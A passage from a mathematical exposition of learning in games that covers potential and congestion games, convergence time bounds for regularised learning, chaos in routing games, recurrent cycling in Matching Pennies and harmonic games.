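One of the integrals can be negative as long as the other outweighs it, so a player who is very close to the equilibrium can make up for one who is far from it. One of Hirota's examples adds a coordination action to Rock-Paper-Scissors, which pays 2 to each player if both choose it and nothing to a player who chooses it alone. Row initially coordinates with probability 0.1 and Column with probability 0.96. Column's probability falls at first because Row rarely coordinates, but $E$ is positive and both end up coordinating.

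In two-action coordination games such as the stag hunt, the test identifies the whole basin of attraction. A related bound limits how long convergence takes. If both hunters start by hunting stag with probability 0.9, stag's score advantage grows at a rate of at least $4(0.9)-3=0.6$, so the probability of hunting hare is at most $\frac19e^{-0.6t}$ and falls below 1% by about $t=4$.

The test misses more of the basin as the number of actions grows. Hirota drew 100 random games for each number of actions and picked a strict equilibrium in each. With three actions, 83% of starting points converged to it and the basic test certified 48%. With four actions the figures were 68% and 7%, and with six they were 57% and 0.1%. The test remains useful for following a path numerically, because every path that converges to the equilibrium eventually enters the certified region.

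### Potential games

The stag hunt has a further property that rules out cycling altogether. Consider the function

$$\Phi(p,q)=pq+3(1-p)(1-q).$$

The function $\Phi$ equals 1 at joint stag, 3 at joint hare, and 0 when only one hunter hunts the stag. If either hunter changes her strategy alone, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as her payoff. A function with this property is called a potential, and a game that has one is a potential game. A higher potential need not mean higher payoffs. Here $\Phi$ is higher at joint hare, where both hunters earn less, because a hunter loses more by deviating alone from joint hare than from joint stag.

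The best-known potential games are congestion games, in which players choose roads or other resources whose cost depends on how many players use them. The potential adds up what each resource would cost with one user, with two, and so on up to its current number, and then sums these totals over all resources. When a player switches resources, the potential changes by exactly the change in her own cost, so any switch that lowers her cost also lowers the potential.

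Under regularised learning in continuous time, a potential that records payoffs never falls. Suppose that a player's scores change from $y$ to $y'$ and her strategy from $x$ to $x'$. Each strategy is optimal for its own scores, so

$$\sum_a x_a y_a-h(x)\ \ge\ \sum_a x'_a y_a-h(x'),\qquad \sum_a x'_a y'_a-h(x')\ \ge\ \sum_a x_a y'_a-h(x).$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $\sum_a (x'_a-x_a)(y'_a-y_a)\ge 0$. Over a short time the scores change in proportion to current payoffs, so $\sum_a \dot x_a v_a\ge 0$. This sum is the player's contribution to the growth of $\Phi$. For logit learning it equals the variance of her payoff across actions, and in the stag hunt

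$$\dot\Phi=p(1-p)(4q-3)^2+q(1-q)(4p-3)^2.$$

Play cannot keep returning to a profile after leaving it, because $\Phi$ is bounded and would have to decrease on the way back.

For logit learning, a rising potential implies convergence to a Nash equilibrium in almost all potential games, namely those where the replicator equation has isolated rest points. For congestion games, Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009) proved that continuous-time logit learning approaches the set of weakly stable equilibria from almost every start. An equilibrium is weakly stable if players who mix stay indifferent when any one of the others switches to a single action from her mixture. The mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt fails this condition, since a hunter who knows that the other will hunt the stag strictly prefers to join her. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that for almost every choice of costs, all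 weakly stable equilibria are pure. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) cites a version for discrete rounds, in which randomised variants of multiplicative weights reach a pure equilibrium with high probability if the learning rate is small enough.

Vanishing regret alone would not guarantee any of this. In the coordination game with payoffs 1 and √2, which is also a potential game, players who alternate forever between the two pure equilibria have no regret.

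### Current and cumulative payoffs

The potential may rise forever without play approaching an equilibrium, because a regularised learner responds to cumulative payoffs, while equilibrium depends on current payoffs.

The counterexample of Anagnostides and colleagues keeps this mismatch going for ever. A projection learner climbs a smooth objective with 1,026 coordinates. Two of them follow the curve

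$$x_2=\sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi x_1}{1-x_1}\Big),$$

so $x_1$ creeps towards 1 while $x_2$ swings between −1 and 1 without end, ever more slowly. The other 1,024 coordinates start at zero, the lowest value allowed. Raising one of them would increase the objective only while $x_2$ is in a narrow band assigned to that coordinate, and would lower it the rest of the time. On each swing, $x_2$ spends at most one-sixteenth as long inside a given band as outside it. The coordinate's cumulative slope therefore stays negative, and projection keeps it at zero. But the bands overlap and cover the whole range of $x_2$, so at every moment some coordinate offers a gain that the learner does not take. Ordinary projected gradient ascent would take it at once, because it follows the current slope.

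The objective in this construction is infinitely differentiable but not analytic, meaning that near some points no power series reproduces it. It flattens out so quickly near $x_1=1$ that an endless path can still climb only a finite height. Analytic functions cannot do this. Let $E(t)$ be the gap between the objective's limiting value and its current value. For projection learning on an analytic objective, Anagnostides and colleagues show that, once the gap is small,

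$$\|\dot x\|\ge cE^{\theta},\qquad \dot E=-\|\dot x\|^2,$$

for some $c>0$ and some $\theta$ between ½ and 1, excluding 1. The length of the remaining path is then

$$\int\|\dot x\|\,dt=\int\frac{-\dot E}{\|\dot x\|}\,dt\ \le\ \int\frac{-\dot E}{cE^{\theta}}\,dt\ \le\ \frac{E(t_0)^{1-\theta}}{c(1-\theta)},$$

where $t_0$ is the time from which the bound holds. A path of finite length must converge to a point. Once play has nearly settled, current payoffs barely change, so the running totals eventually line up with them and the limit satisfies the equilibrium condition.

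The potential of a finite game is a polynomial in the players' probabilities and hence analytic. Projection learning therefore converges to a Nash equilibrium in every finite potential game from any initial scores, even if the equilibria form a continuum. The counterexample does not apply directly to steep regularisers, which never set a probability to exactly zero.

### How long convergence takes

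When all players update their strategies by finite amounts in discrete rounds, the potential still rises if the learning rate $\eta$ is small, as Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) show in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*. A player's move from $x^t_i$ to $x^{t+1}_i$ would improve her payoff against the others' current strategies by at least $\frac1\eta\|x^{t+1}_i-x^t_i\|^2$. Because everyone moves at once, the combined gain can shrink by at most $\frac L2\|x^{t+1}-x^t\|^2$, where $L$ bounds how fast the potential's gradient changes. For $\eta\le 1/L$ this reduction is at most half of the gain, so each round raises the potential by at least $\frac1{2\eta}\|x^{t+1}-x^t\|^2$. If the players move one at a time, the potential never falls at any learning rate.

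The potential is bounded, so the moves must shrink to zero. But small moves do not imply that play is near an equilibrium. Suppose a player's first action has paid 1 and her second action 0 for a thousand rounds, and the payoffs then switch. Her strategy barely changes, so play seems to have come to rest even though the first action is now the worse one. The scores take about another thousand rounds to level.

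A chain of such delays can make learning extremely slow. Suppose two players have coordinated on a payoff of 10 for 1,000 rounds, and one of them could now get 11 from an action that would have earned nothing in those rounds. That action's score is 10,000 behind and catches up by 1 per round, so the player needs about 10,000 more rounds to switch. If the next improvement then requires the other player to adopt an action that would also have earned nothing up to that point, the wait is even longer.

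Anagnostides and colleagues build a game for two players with $m$ actions each and identical payoffs, in which the payoffs 3, 4, 5 and so on up to $2m-1$ lie along a spiral through the payoff table. Each step along the spiral requires one player to switch, and there are no shortcuts. If $T_k$ is the number of rounds that play spends around payoff $k$, then

$$T_k+T_{k-1}\ \ge\ \frac12\sum_{\ell=4}^{k-2}(\ell-2)\,T_\ell .$$

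Each stage lasts longer than the earlier ones by a growing factor. Getting close to an equilibrium takes at least $2^{cm\log m}$ rounds for some constant $c>0$. Here "close" means that no player could gain more by deviating than an amount that shrinks only polynomially in $m$. This lower bound holds for every regulariser that treats all actions alike, including those of logit and projection learning, and for learning rates that are constant or fall like $t^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha<1$. Gradient ascent that responds to current payoffs needs only polynomially many rounds to reach the same precision.

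Fictitious play can be slower still when there are many players. If each of $n$ players has two actions, the pure profiles are the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube, and each edge is one player's switch. A "snake" is a path along the edges in which no corner is adjacent to an earlier one, except the one just before it. Snakes can be as long as a constant fraction of $2^n$. Suppose every player's payoff is the current corner's position along the snake, or zero off the snake. Fictitious play that starts at the beginning then has to follow the whole snake and spends at least $(k-1)!$ rounds at the $k$th corner, so the total time is doubly exponential in the number of players. A table of the common payoff has $2^n$ entries, so the time is closer to singly exponential in the size of the table. Whether regularised learning with a small learning rate can be as slow remains open.

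Anagnostides and colleagues also prove an upper bound for a modified process. The players take turns and use any rule with vanishing regret, but a player adopts the strategy her rule selects only if it improves her current payoff by at least $\epsilon$. Every change then raises the potential by at least $\epsilon$, so the number of changes is at most the range of the potential divided by $\epsilon$. Between changes the other players' strategies stay fixed, so a player who kept passing up a substantial gain would build up regret. Her rule must therefore select an improvement before the elapsed time has grown by more than a factor of about $1+C/\epsilon$, for some constant $C$. Multiplying these factors gives at most $\exp(O(1/\epsilon^2))$ rounds until no player can gain more than $2\epsilon$. The spiral game shows that this upper bound must also be exponential.

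### Large steps: cycles and chaos

If the learning rate is large and fixed, the potential can fall. For example, if two drivers start on the same road and each responds by moving to the empty one, they meet there, both move back, and keep switching forever. Each move would have shortened the driver's own travel time if the other driver had stayed.

Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that multiplicative weights can do the same with mixed strategies. In their example, two drivers choose between identical roads A and B, and a driver pays ½ for each car on her road, including her own. The learning rate is 10. If both start with the same probability $p$ of taking road A, they stay identical, and the difference $z$ between their scores for A and B changes each round by

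$$z\ \to\ z-10\,(p-\tfrac12).$$

Play that starts at $p=\frac12$ stays there, but each round multiplies a small deviation of $z$ from zero by $1-\frac{10}{4}=-1.5$, so play overshoots by more each time. If the drivers start with the same $p$, then from almost every starting value they end up alternating between $p\approx0.855$ and $p\approx0.145$. When the roads have different costs and the learning rate is 40, there is an orbit that repeats every three rounds. By a theorem of Li and Yorke, the process then has periodic orbits of every period and is chaotic: there are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together and move apart again infinitely often.

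These examples depend on the drivers starting out identical. In the game with equal roads, if their probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of taking road A differ at all, the difference between their values of $z$ grows by $10(p_1-p_2)$ each round. In the end each driver has a road to herself, which is a strict equilibrium.

A small change to the update rule also prevents the cycle. The linear variant of multiplicative weights multiplies an action's probability by $1-\varepsilon\times\text{cost}$ instead of by an exponential of its cost. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that this variant lowers the expected potential in every round in any congestion game, even with large learning rates, as long as the multipliers stay positive. In the example with equal roads, the value of $\varepsilon$ that corresponds to a learning rate of 10 takes identical drivers almost exactly to $p=\frac12$ in one round.

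Chaos does not depend on a coincidence of starting points when a large population of drivers learns together. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021), in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, treat each driver as a negligible part of the traffic, so that a single number $x$, the share on road A, describes the state. The cost of each road is proportional to its traffic, and at equilibrium a share $b$ takes road A. For any steep regulariser that treats the roads alike, with penalty $r(x)$, the share changes according to

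$$r'(x_{n+1})=r'(x_n)-a\,(x_n-b),$$

where $a$ is the learning rate times the total traffic. Doubling the traffic has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, because it doubles all cost differences. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies a small deviation by $1-a/r''(b)$, so the equilibrium is stable if $a<2r''(b)$. For logit learning the limit is $2/(b(1-b))$, which is 8 when the roads are equally good. The logarithmic barrier raises it to 16.

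With enough traffic, almost every starting share on equal roads leads to an alternation between two shares that add up to one, but unequal roads always lead to chaos. To see why, suppose $b<\frac12$ and start from a share $x_0$ with $3b-1<x_0<b$. If $a$ is large, almost everyone takes road A in the next round, so $x_0+x_1+x_2>3b$. Road A has then been busier over the three rounds than at equilibrium, so its score has fallen relative to road B's. Hence $x_3<x_0<x_1$, which implies that an orbit of period three exists. With equal roads, $3b-1$ equals $b$, so no such starting share exists.

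Chaos can occur even when the equilibrium is stable. With the entropy, the Tsallis entropies with $q<1$ or the logarithmic barrier, a stable equilibrium attracts every interior starting point. But Bielawski and colleagues combine the entropy with a shifted logarithmic barrier and find that, for $b=0.61$ and $a=3.25$, the equilibrium attracts nearby starting points while other starting points produce chaotic paths.

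Throughout, the time average of $x$ converges to $b$, because the sum of all past deviations from $b$ is proportional to the change in $r'(x)$, which stays bounded. However, the swings raise drivers' costs. With equal roads and $a=10$, the share on road A alternates between about 0.855 and 0.145, as in the two-driver example, and the average driver's cost is about 50% higher than at equilibrium. A driver who always took the same road would have a cost a third lower than the average driver's.

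## Matching Pennies in continuous time: permanent cycling around equilibrium

In Matching Pennies, two players, Row and Column, each show one side of a coin. Row wins a penny from Column if the sides match and loses one to Column if they differ. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
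| Row shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell, the loser would gain 2 by switching sides, so the game has no pure equilibrium. If both players show heads, Column would switch to tails. Row would then switch to tails, Column back to heads, and Row back to heads, which returns the players to where they started. The game has no potential either, because a potential would have to rise by 2 at each of these four steps and still return to its starting value. At the only equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time and earns 0 on average.

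### Closed loops

Let $x$ be Row's probability of heads and $y$ Column's. Heads earns Row $4y-2$ more than tails, and it earns Column $2-4x$ more. The replicator equations are therefore

$$\dot x = x(1-x)(4y-2),\qquad \dot y = y(1-y)(2-4x).$$

Now differentiate two logarithms along a path of play:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log[x(1-x)] = (1-2x)(4y-2),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log[y(1-y)] = (1-2y)(2-4x).$$

The first right-hand side equals $-2(1-2x)(1-2y)$ and the second equals $+2(1-2x)(1-2y)$. They cancel, so the product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ stays constant. It reaches its maximum, 1/16, only at the equilibrium. Each smaller positive value corresponds to a closed curve around the equilibrium, and play cycles along this curve forever.

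Suppose Row starts with heads at 0.8 and Column at 0.5, so that the product is 0.04. Column now does better with tails and shows heads less often, which draws Row, who is trying to match, towards tails too. When Row reaches 0.5, $y(1-y)$ must equal 0.16, so Column is at 0.2. Row keeps falling to 0.2, by which time Column is back at 0.5. Column then climbs to 0.8 and Row follows, reaching 0.8 as Column returns to 0.5. Both probabilities cycle between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, with Row a quarter of a cycle behind Column.

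Close to the equilibrium, write $x=\frac12+u$ and $y=\frac12+w$. To first order $\dot u=w$ and $\dot w=-u$, which describes a steady rotation with period $2\pi$, about 6.3. Larger loops take longer. If $A$ is the largest value of $2x-1$ on the loop, the period is

$$4\int_0^A\frac{ds}{\sqrt{(A^2-s^2)(1-s^2)}}.$$

The period is 7.0 for the loop through 0.8 and 12.1 for a loop that reaches 0.99. It grows without limit as loops approach the edge, where the replicator dynamics increase the probability of rare actions very slowly.

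A small disturbance moves play to a neighbouring loop, where it continues to cycle. The equilibrium is therefore Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. This stability holds only in continuous time, because in discrete rounds the same learning rules make play overshoot the loop and spiral outwards.

Projection learning also cycles. While both players mix, $\dot x = 2y-1$ and $\dot y=1-2x$, so play moves in circles, all with period $\pi$. If a circle does not fit inside the square of possible strategies, play runs partly along the edge. Suppose Column's scores for heads and tails start equal, while Row's score for heads starts 2 ahead of its score for tails. Play then stays on the edge of the square and completes each circuit in 5 units of time, including a rest of a quarter of a unit at each corner. If Row's initial lead is 3 instead, the players start with the same strategies and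 follow the same route, but they rest three times as long at each corner and take 7 units to complete the circuit.

### Averages and regret

Although the strategies never settle, their averages do. Let $z$ be Row's score for heads minus her score for tails. It grows at the rate $4y-2$, so integrating and dividing by time gives

$$\text{average of } y \;-\;\tfrac12 \;=\; \frac{z(t)-z(0)}{4t}.$$

Under logit learning, $z=\log\frac{x}{1-x}$, and it stays between $-\log4$ and $\log4$ on the loop through 0.8. Column's average probability of heads up to time $t$ is therefore within $0.7/t$ of one half, even though her current probability keeps swinging.

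Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that time averages converge in this way under any regulariser, in every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. The proof has two parts. One is that the differences between a player's scores stay bounded, which follows from the constant of motion derived below. The other is the fact behind fictitious play in two-player games: an action's average past payoff equals its payoff against the opponent's average strategy $\bar q$. For any two actions, therefore,

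$$v_a(\bar q)-v_b(\bar q)=\frac{\text{change in the score difference of } a \text{ and } b}{t}\;\to\;0.$$

In the limit, each player's actions all earn the same payoff against the opponent's average strategy, so the two averages form an equilibrium. If the game has several equilibria, the averages approach the set of them.

The step from average payoffs to average strategies works only with two players. With three, an action's payoff depends on products of the opponents' probabilities, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. Suppose two opponents always show the same side as each other, heads half the time and tails half the time. A third player who bets that they match always wins, but she would win only half the time if they played independently with the same averages. The score differences must also stay bounded. In Shapley's game, which has only two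 players, they grow in proportion to time and the averages never settle.

The result also follows from vanishing regret, even without an interior equilibrium. Let $g$ be Row's average payoff, and let $r_R$ and $r_C$ be the two players' average regrets. No action earns Row more than $g+r_R$ against Column's average strategy, and none earns Column more than $-g+r_C$ against Row's. If both play their average strategies, Row therefore gets at least $g-r_C$ and can gain at most $r_R+r_C$ by deviating. The same limit applies to Column. This argument also depends on Column's average payoff being exactly $-g$. *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) lists the convergence of averages under no-regret learning in two-player zero-sum games as a classical result.

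Row's average regret vanishes even though play keeps cycling. On the loop through 0.8, her total regret rises to $\log 4$, about 1.39, each time she reaches 0.2, and falls back to zero each time she returns to 0.8. Her average regret is therefore at most $1.39/t$. Her total payoff always lies between −0.22 and 0, so her average payoff converges to the equilibrium payoff.

### The recurrence theorem

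When players have more than two actions, the loops need not close, but almost every path is recurrent, meaning that it keeps returning close to its start. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove this for regularised learning in any two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, even when the players use different regularisers.

The proof describes play by score differences instead of scores. For each player, $z_a$ is the score of action $a$ minus the score of a fixed benchmark action. Scores can grow forever while the strategies stay on the same loops, as would happen if every payoff in Matching Pennies were 1 higher. Choice maps depend only on score differences, so the current differences are enough to determine how the differences evolve.

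The next step is volume preservation. Consider a cloud of starting points in the space of score differences and let each point move as learning dictates. By a formula due to Liouville, the volume of the cloud changes at a rate equal to the integral over it of

$$\sum_i\sum_a \frac{\partial \dot z_{ia}}{\partial z_{ia}},$$

where $i$ runs over the players. Every term is zero. The payoffs to a player's actions depend only on what the others do, so the speed of her score differences does not depend on her own score differences at all. In Matching Pennies this is easy to picture. Over a very short time, each point of the cloud moves sideways by a distance that depends only on its height, and up or down by a distance that depends only on its horizontal position. Either movement is like pushing a pack of cards askew, which changes its shape but not its area.

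Volume preservation alone doesn't prevent the cloud from drifting away for ever. This is where the proof uses the zero-sum property. Let $p$ and $q$ be the current strategies of Row and Column, $p^*$ and $q^*$ their strategies at an interior equilibrium, and $u$ Row's payoff. Consider each player's Fenchel coupling between her equilibrium strategy and her scores, the same measure of distance as in the proof that dominated strategies disappear. It changes at a rate equal to her current payoff minus what her equilibrium strategy would earn at that moment. For the sum $G$ of the two couplings,

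$$\dot G=\big[u(p,q)-u(p^*,q)\big]+\big[-u(p,q)+u(p,q^*)\big]=u(p,q^*)-u(p^*,q).$$

At an interior equilibrium each player is indifferent between all her actions. Row therefore gets the same payoff from any $p$ against $q^*$, and Column's choice of $q$ does not change the payoff against $p^*$. Both terms on the right equal the equilibrium payoff $u(p^*,q^*)$, so $\dot G=0$ and $G$ is the constant of motion. For logit learning, $G$ is the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which in Matching Pennies equals $-\frac12\log[16\,x(1-x)y(1-y)]$. For projection learning, it is half the squared distance to the equilibrium as long as every action is in use, so those loops are circles.

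A constant $G$ keeps the score differences bounded. The gap between a player's highest and lowest scores is at most

$$\frac{G+\max h-\min h}{p_{\min}},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability in her equilibrium strategy. This bound is useful only if the equilibrium is interior, so that $p_{\min}>0$. It also depends on $G$ being a sum. In the stag hunt, logit learning preserves the *difference* between the two players' divergences, and since both can grow together without limit, play escapes to a pure equilibrium.

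The last ingredient is a theorem that Poincaré proved in 1890 while studying the motion of three bodies under gravity: if a flow preserves volume and all its paths are bounded, almost every path is recurrent. Take a small ball of starting points and follow it for one unit of time, two units, and so on. The images all have the same volume and lie in the same bounded region, so they cannot all be separate. Suppose the images after 5 and 12 units overlap. Running both backwards for 5 units shows that the image after 7 units overlaps the original ball, so some points have returned to it. Since the choice map is continuous, strategies return close to their starting point whenever the score differences do.

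The theorem doesn't limit how long a return takes. Matching Pennies has two score differences and one conserved quantity, so each path stays on a closed curve. Two players with three actions each have four score differences, so one conserved quantity still leaves a three-dimensional surface, on which paths can continue without ever repeating.

### Networks of opponents

The same proof covers networks in which each player faces several opponents at once. Every linked pair plays a zero-sum game, each player uses one strategy against all her neighbours, and her payoff is the sum over her games. Write $u_{ij}$ for what $i$ earns against $j$, $u_i$ for her total payoff, and $p^*$ for an interior equilibrium. The players' current payoffs add up to zero, so the sum of their Fenchel couplings is constant if the payoffs of their equilibrium strategies do too. They do, because

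$$\sum_i u_i(p_i^*,p_{-i})=\sum_{i,j}u_{ij}(p_i^*,p_j)=-\sum_{i,j}u_{ji}(p_j,p_i^*)=-\sum_j u_j(p_j,p^*_{-j})=-\sum_j u_j(p^*)=0,$$

where the last step but one uses indifference at the interior equilibrium. Payoffs in a network are still linear in the opponents' strategies, since they add up pair by pair without products. The argument about time averages therefore carries over too, however many players there are.

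Suppose three players each play Matching Pennies with the other two, where the first tries to match the second, the second the third, and the third the first. Every profile in which all three show heads with the same probability is an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a line. Each interior point of the line gives a constant of motion, and together these constants confine play to closed loops around the line. Mertikopoulos and colleagues simulated networks of this kind with logit and projection learning and found such loops in both. When they gave the three games different stakes, the line and the loops moved, but play still cycled. Play also keeps cycling when one player's payoffs are multiplied by a positive factor, because a suitably weighted sum of the couplings stays constant.

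### Zero-sum games without an interior equilibrium

In a variant of Matching Pennies, Row has a third option, a gamble that wins 3 if Column shows heads and loses 5 if she shows tails. No strategy dominates the gamble, because it is Row's best choice whenever Column shows heads more than two-thirds of the time. But it loses 1 on average when Column mixes heads and tails equally. At the only equilibrium, both players mix heads and tails equally and Row never gambles.

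Row is no longer indifferent between all her options at equilibrium, so $G$ is no longer constant. The formula above now gives $\dot G=-x_G$, where $x_G$ is the probability of the gamble. Since $G$ cannot fall below zero, the integral of $x_G$ over all time is at most the initial value of $G$. If both players use logit learning and start with level scores, that value is $\log 1.5$, so over all time Row gambles for the equivalent of at most 0.41 time units. Because the integral is finite and her probabilities change at a bounded rate, $x_G$ must tend to zero. As it does, $G$ levels off and the players are left with ordinary Matching Pennies, in which they cycle except from special starting points.

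Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove a general version. An action is essential if some equilibrium uses it. Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, guarantees an equilibrium in which the players use all their essential actions and every other action earns strictly less. $G$, measured from this equilibrium, falls while players use inessential actions, and the probabilities of those actions tend to zero, leaving play among the essential actions. Play is recurrent from the start if every action is essential, and it converges to equilibrium if the only equilibrium is pure, because each player then has just one essential action.

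### Why no mixed equilibrium is asymptotically stable

The proof of volume preservation did not use the zero-sum property, so it applies to every finite game. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis et al., 2020) uses this to show that no interior equilibrium is asymptotically stable. If one were, a small ball of score differences around the ones that produce it would eventually lie wholly inside a much smaller ball, so its volume would have shrunk, which contradicts volume preservation.

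Volume preservation permits different kinds of behaviour near a mixed equilibrium. The cloud of points rotates around the equilibrium in Matching Pennies, while at the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt it stretches in one direction as fast as it contracts in another.

The argument does not apply to strict equilibria, because they lie at infinity in the space of score differences. For example, suppose logit learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma face an opponent who always defects, and their score for defecting starts between 0 and 1 above their score for cooperating. Ten units of time later, the lead is between 10 and 11. This range is as wide as before, but the strategies have converged towards defecting, with probabilities of cooperating that initially ran from 0.27 to 0.5 now all below 0.00005.

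Many mixed equilibria leave some actions unused and so lie on the boundary of the strategy space, where a small neighbourhood of strategies can correspond to an infinite volume of score differences. The proof for these equilibria depends on the regulariser. If the regulariser is steep, the learning equation extends to the boundary, and an action with probability zero stays at zero. An asymptotically stable equilibrium must therefore also be asymptotically stable in the smaller game that contains only the actions it uses. It is interior in that game, so the argument for interior equilibria applies.

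Flokas and colleagues show that if the regulariser is not steep, nearby play would drop the unused actions altogether. Suppose that each unused action earns less than the actions in use by at least $c$ throughout a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and that the slopes of the regulariser never differ by more than $K$. After $2K/c$ units of time, the unused actions' accumulated score deficit is too large for any difference in slopes to offset. The players are then in effect learning in the smaller game, where the equilibrium is again interior.

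The theorem has the following exact conditions:

- The game has finitely many players and actions, and all players follow regularised learning in continuous time.
- Each regulariser is strongly convex, continuous up to the boundary, and twice continuously differentiable in the interior.
- The inverse of its matrix of second derivatives extends to the boundary without changing infinitely fast there. The regulariser is either steep or has bounded slopes, and the extended matrix keeps the rank appropriate to each case.
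- For equilibria that are not interior, every unused action must earn strictly less than the actions in use. Ritzberger showed that all equilibria have this property in almost all games.

The entropy and quadratic penalties satisfy the conditions on the regulariser. The Tsallis entropies with $q$ strictly between 1 and 2 fail the condition about the boundary, but the argument for interior equilibria does not depend on that condition. Since strict equilibria are always asymptotically stable, the asymptotically stable points of regularised learning are exactly the strict equilibria in almost all games. A game without a pure equilibrium has no asymptotically stable points.

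The theorem does not extend to Taylor and Jonker's model, because a single population plays against itself there and the terms in Liouville's formula need not vanish.

Volume preservation also excludes larger attracting sets. Flokas and colleagues prove that no closed set in the interior of the strategy space is asymptotically stable, so regularised learning has no stable limit cycles there. With a steep regulariser, every asymptotically stable set must contain at least one pure profile. In a later paper, *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) prove a stronger result that covers Matching Pennies. They use the preference graph, which has an arrow from one pure profile to another whenever the player who switches gains or is indifferent. If every profile can be reached from every other by following arrows, no closed set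 smaller than the whole strategy space is asymptotically stable. Matching Pennies meets this condition because its arrows form a ring through all four profiles.

### Potential and harmonic parts

Candogan and co-authors showed that every finite game is the sum of a potential game and a *harmonic* game, in which the incentives to deviate form cycles. In a game with two players and two actions each, the split can be calculated from the switching player's gain at each step around the four cells of the payoff table. The harmonic part has the average gain at every step, and the potential part has the remainder. In Matching Pennies the gains are 2, 2, 2, 2, so the game is entirely harmonic. In the stag hunt, starting from joint stag, they are −1, 3, −3, 1, which add up to zero, so there is no harmonic part.

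Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *No-regret learning in harmonic games*, use a broader definition due to Abdou and co-authors, which gives each action $b$ of player $i$ a positive weight $\mu_{ib}$. A game is harmonic if some choice of weights satisfies

$$\sum_i\sum_b \mu_{ib}\,\big[u_i(a)-u_i(b,a_{-i})\big]=0\quad\text{for every combination of actions } a.$$

At every outcome, the weighted incentives to move there balance the weighted incentives to leave. For any fixed weights, the split into a potential and a harmonic part is unique, except for payoffs that a player's own choice cannot affect.

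One of their examples is a siege. An army decides whether to attack a fortress, and the fortress decides whether to prepare its defences.

| | Fortress defends | Fortress does not defend |
|---|---|---|
| Army attacks | −3, 1 | 2, −4 |
| Army stays away | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The game is not zero-sum, because the army loses 3 from a failed attack while the fortress gains only 1. The gains from switching are 3, 1, 2 and 5, going round the table from the top left cell to the bottom left and onwards. Because these numbers differ, the siege would have a potential part if the weights were equal. But if we give attacking and staying away weights 1 and 5, and defending and not defending weights 2 and 3, the balance condition holds in all four cells and the game is harmonic.

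Dividing each player's weights by their total gives the equilibrium: the army attacks with probability 1/6 and the fortress defends with probability 2/5. The weights also give the constant of motion. If $x$ is the probability of attack and $y$ that of defence, logit learning preserves

$$x\,(1-x)^5\,y^2\,(1-y)^3.$$

If the army initially attacks with probability ½ and the fortress initially defends with probability 2/5, the probability of attack oscillates forever between 0.02 and 0.5, and the probability of defence between 0.11 and 0.76.

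In general, let $m_i$ be the total of player $i$'s weights and $q_i$ the mixed strategy proportional to them. Legacci and colleagues prove that a game is harmonic with these weights exactly when

$$\sum_i m_i\big[u_i(p)-u_i(q_i,p_{-i})\big]=0\quad\text{for every profile of mixed strategies } p.$$

The left-hand side is the rate of change of the sum of the players' Fenchel couplings to $q$, weighted by $m_i$. This sum is therefore constant if and only if the game is harmonic. The rest of the recurrence proof is unchanged, so almost every path of regularised learning is recurrent in every harmonic game, with any number of players and any regularisers. An earlier result covered only the replicator dynamics with equal weights.

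Two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium are harmonic, with the equilibrium probabilities as weights. With more than two players, the zero-sum property alone puts no constraint on learning dynamics, because any game, including the stag hunt, becomes zero-sum if we add a dummy player whose payoff is minus the sum of the others' payoffs. The stag hunt also has an interior equilibrium, so having one doesn't guarantee recurrence either. In harmonic games with three or more players, play is recurrent, but its time average need not approach an equilibrium.

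Potential games and harmonic games are the two pure cases. In a game with both parts, their relative size does not determine whether play cycles or converges. In a two-by-two game, if all four gains round the table are positive, suitable weights always exist and play cycles, however unequal the gains are. If the gains are instead 5, 5, 5 and −1, the harmonic part is the larger under equal weights, contributing 3.5 to every step, but the negative gain gives one player a dominant action. Once that player has learned to play it, the opponent has a clear best reply, and play converges to a strict equilibrium from every starting point.

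## Matching Pennies in discrete rounds: outward spirals and rules that settle

When logit learners play Matching Pennies in continuous time, the product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ stays constant and play cycles on a closed loop. Here $x$ is Row's probability of heads and $y$ is Column's. In discrete rounds the same rule becomes multiplicative weights, and the loops no longer close. Let $z_R=\log\frac{x}{1-x}$ and $z_C=\log\frac{y}{1-y}$ be the players' log-odds of heads. With learning rate $\eta$, each round changes them to

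$$z_R+\eta\,(4y-2),\qquad z_C+\eta\,(2-4x).$$

Suppose $\eta=0.1$ and play starts at $x=0.8$, $y=0.5$. Column is playing an even mixture, so Row is indifferent and stays at 0.8. Tails earns Column 1.2 more than heads, so Column's log-odds of heads fall from 0 to −0.12 and the probability of heads falls to 0.470. The product $x(1-x)y(1-y)$ drops from 0.0400 to about 0.0399. Smaller products correspond to larger loops, so play has moved outwards.

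In continuous time, Row would have started lowering her own probability as soon as Column moved, which would have kept the product at 0.04. In discrete rounds, she reacts one round late.

### Why every round leads outwards

Consider minus half the logarithm of the product,

$$F=-\tfrac12\log\big[x(1-x)\,y(1-y)\big]=\log\!\big(2\cosh\tfrac{z_R}{2}\big)+\log\!\big(2\cosh\tfrac{z_C}{2}\big).$$

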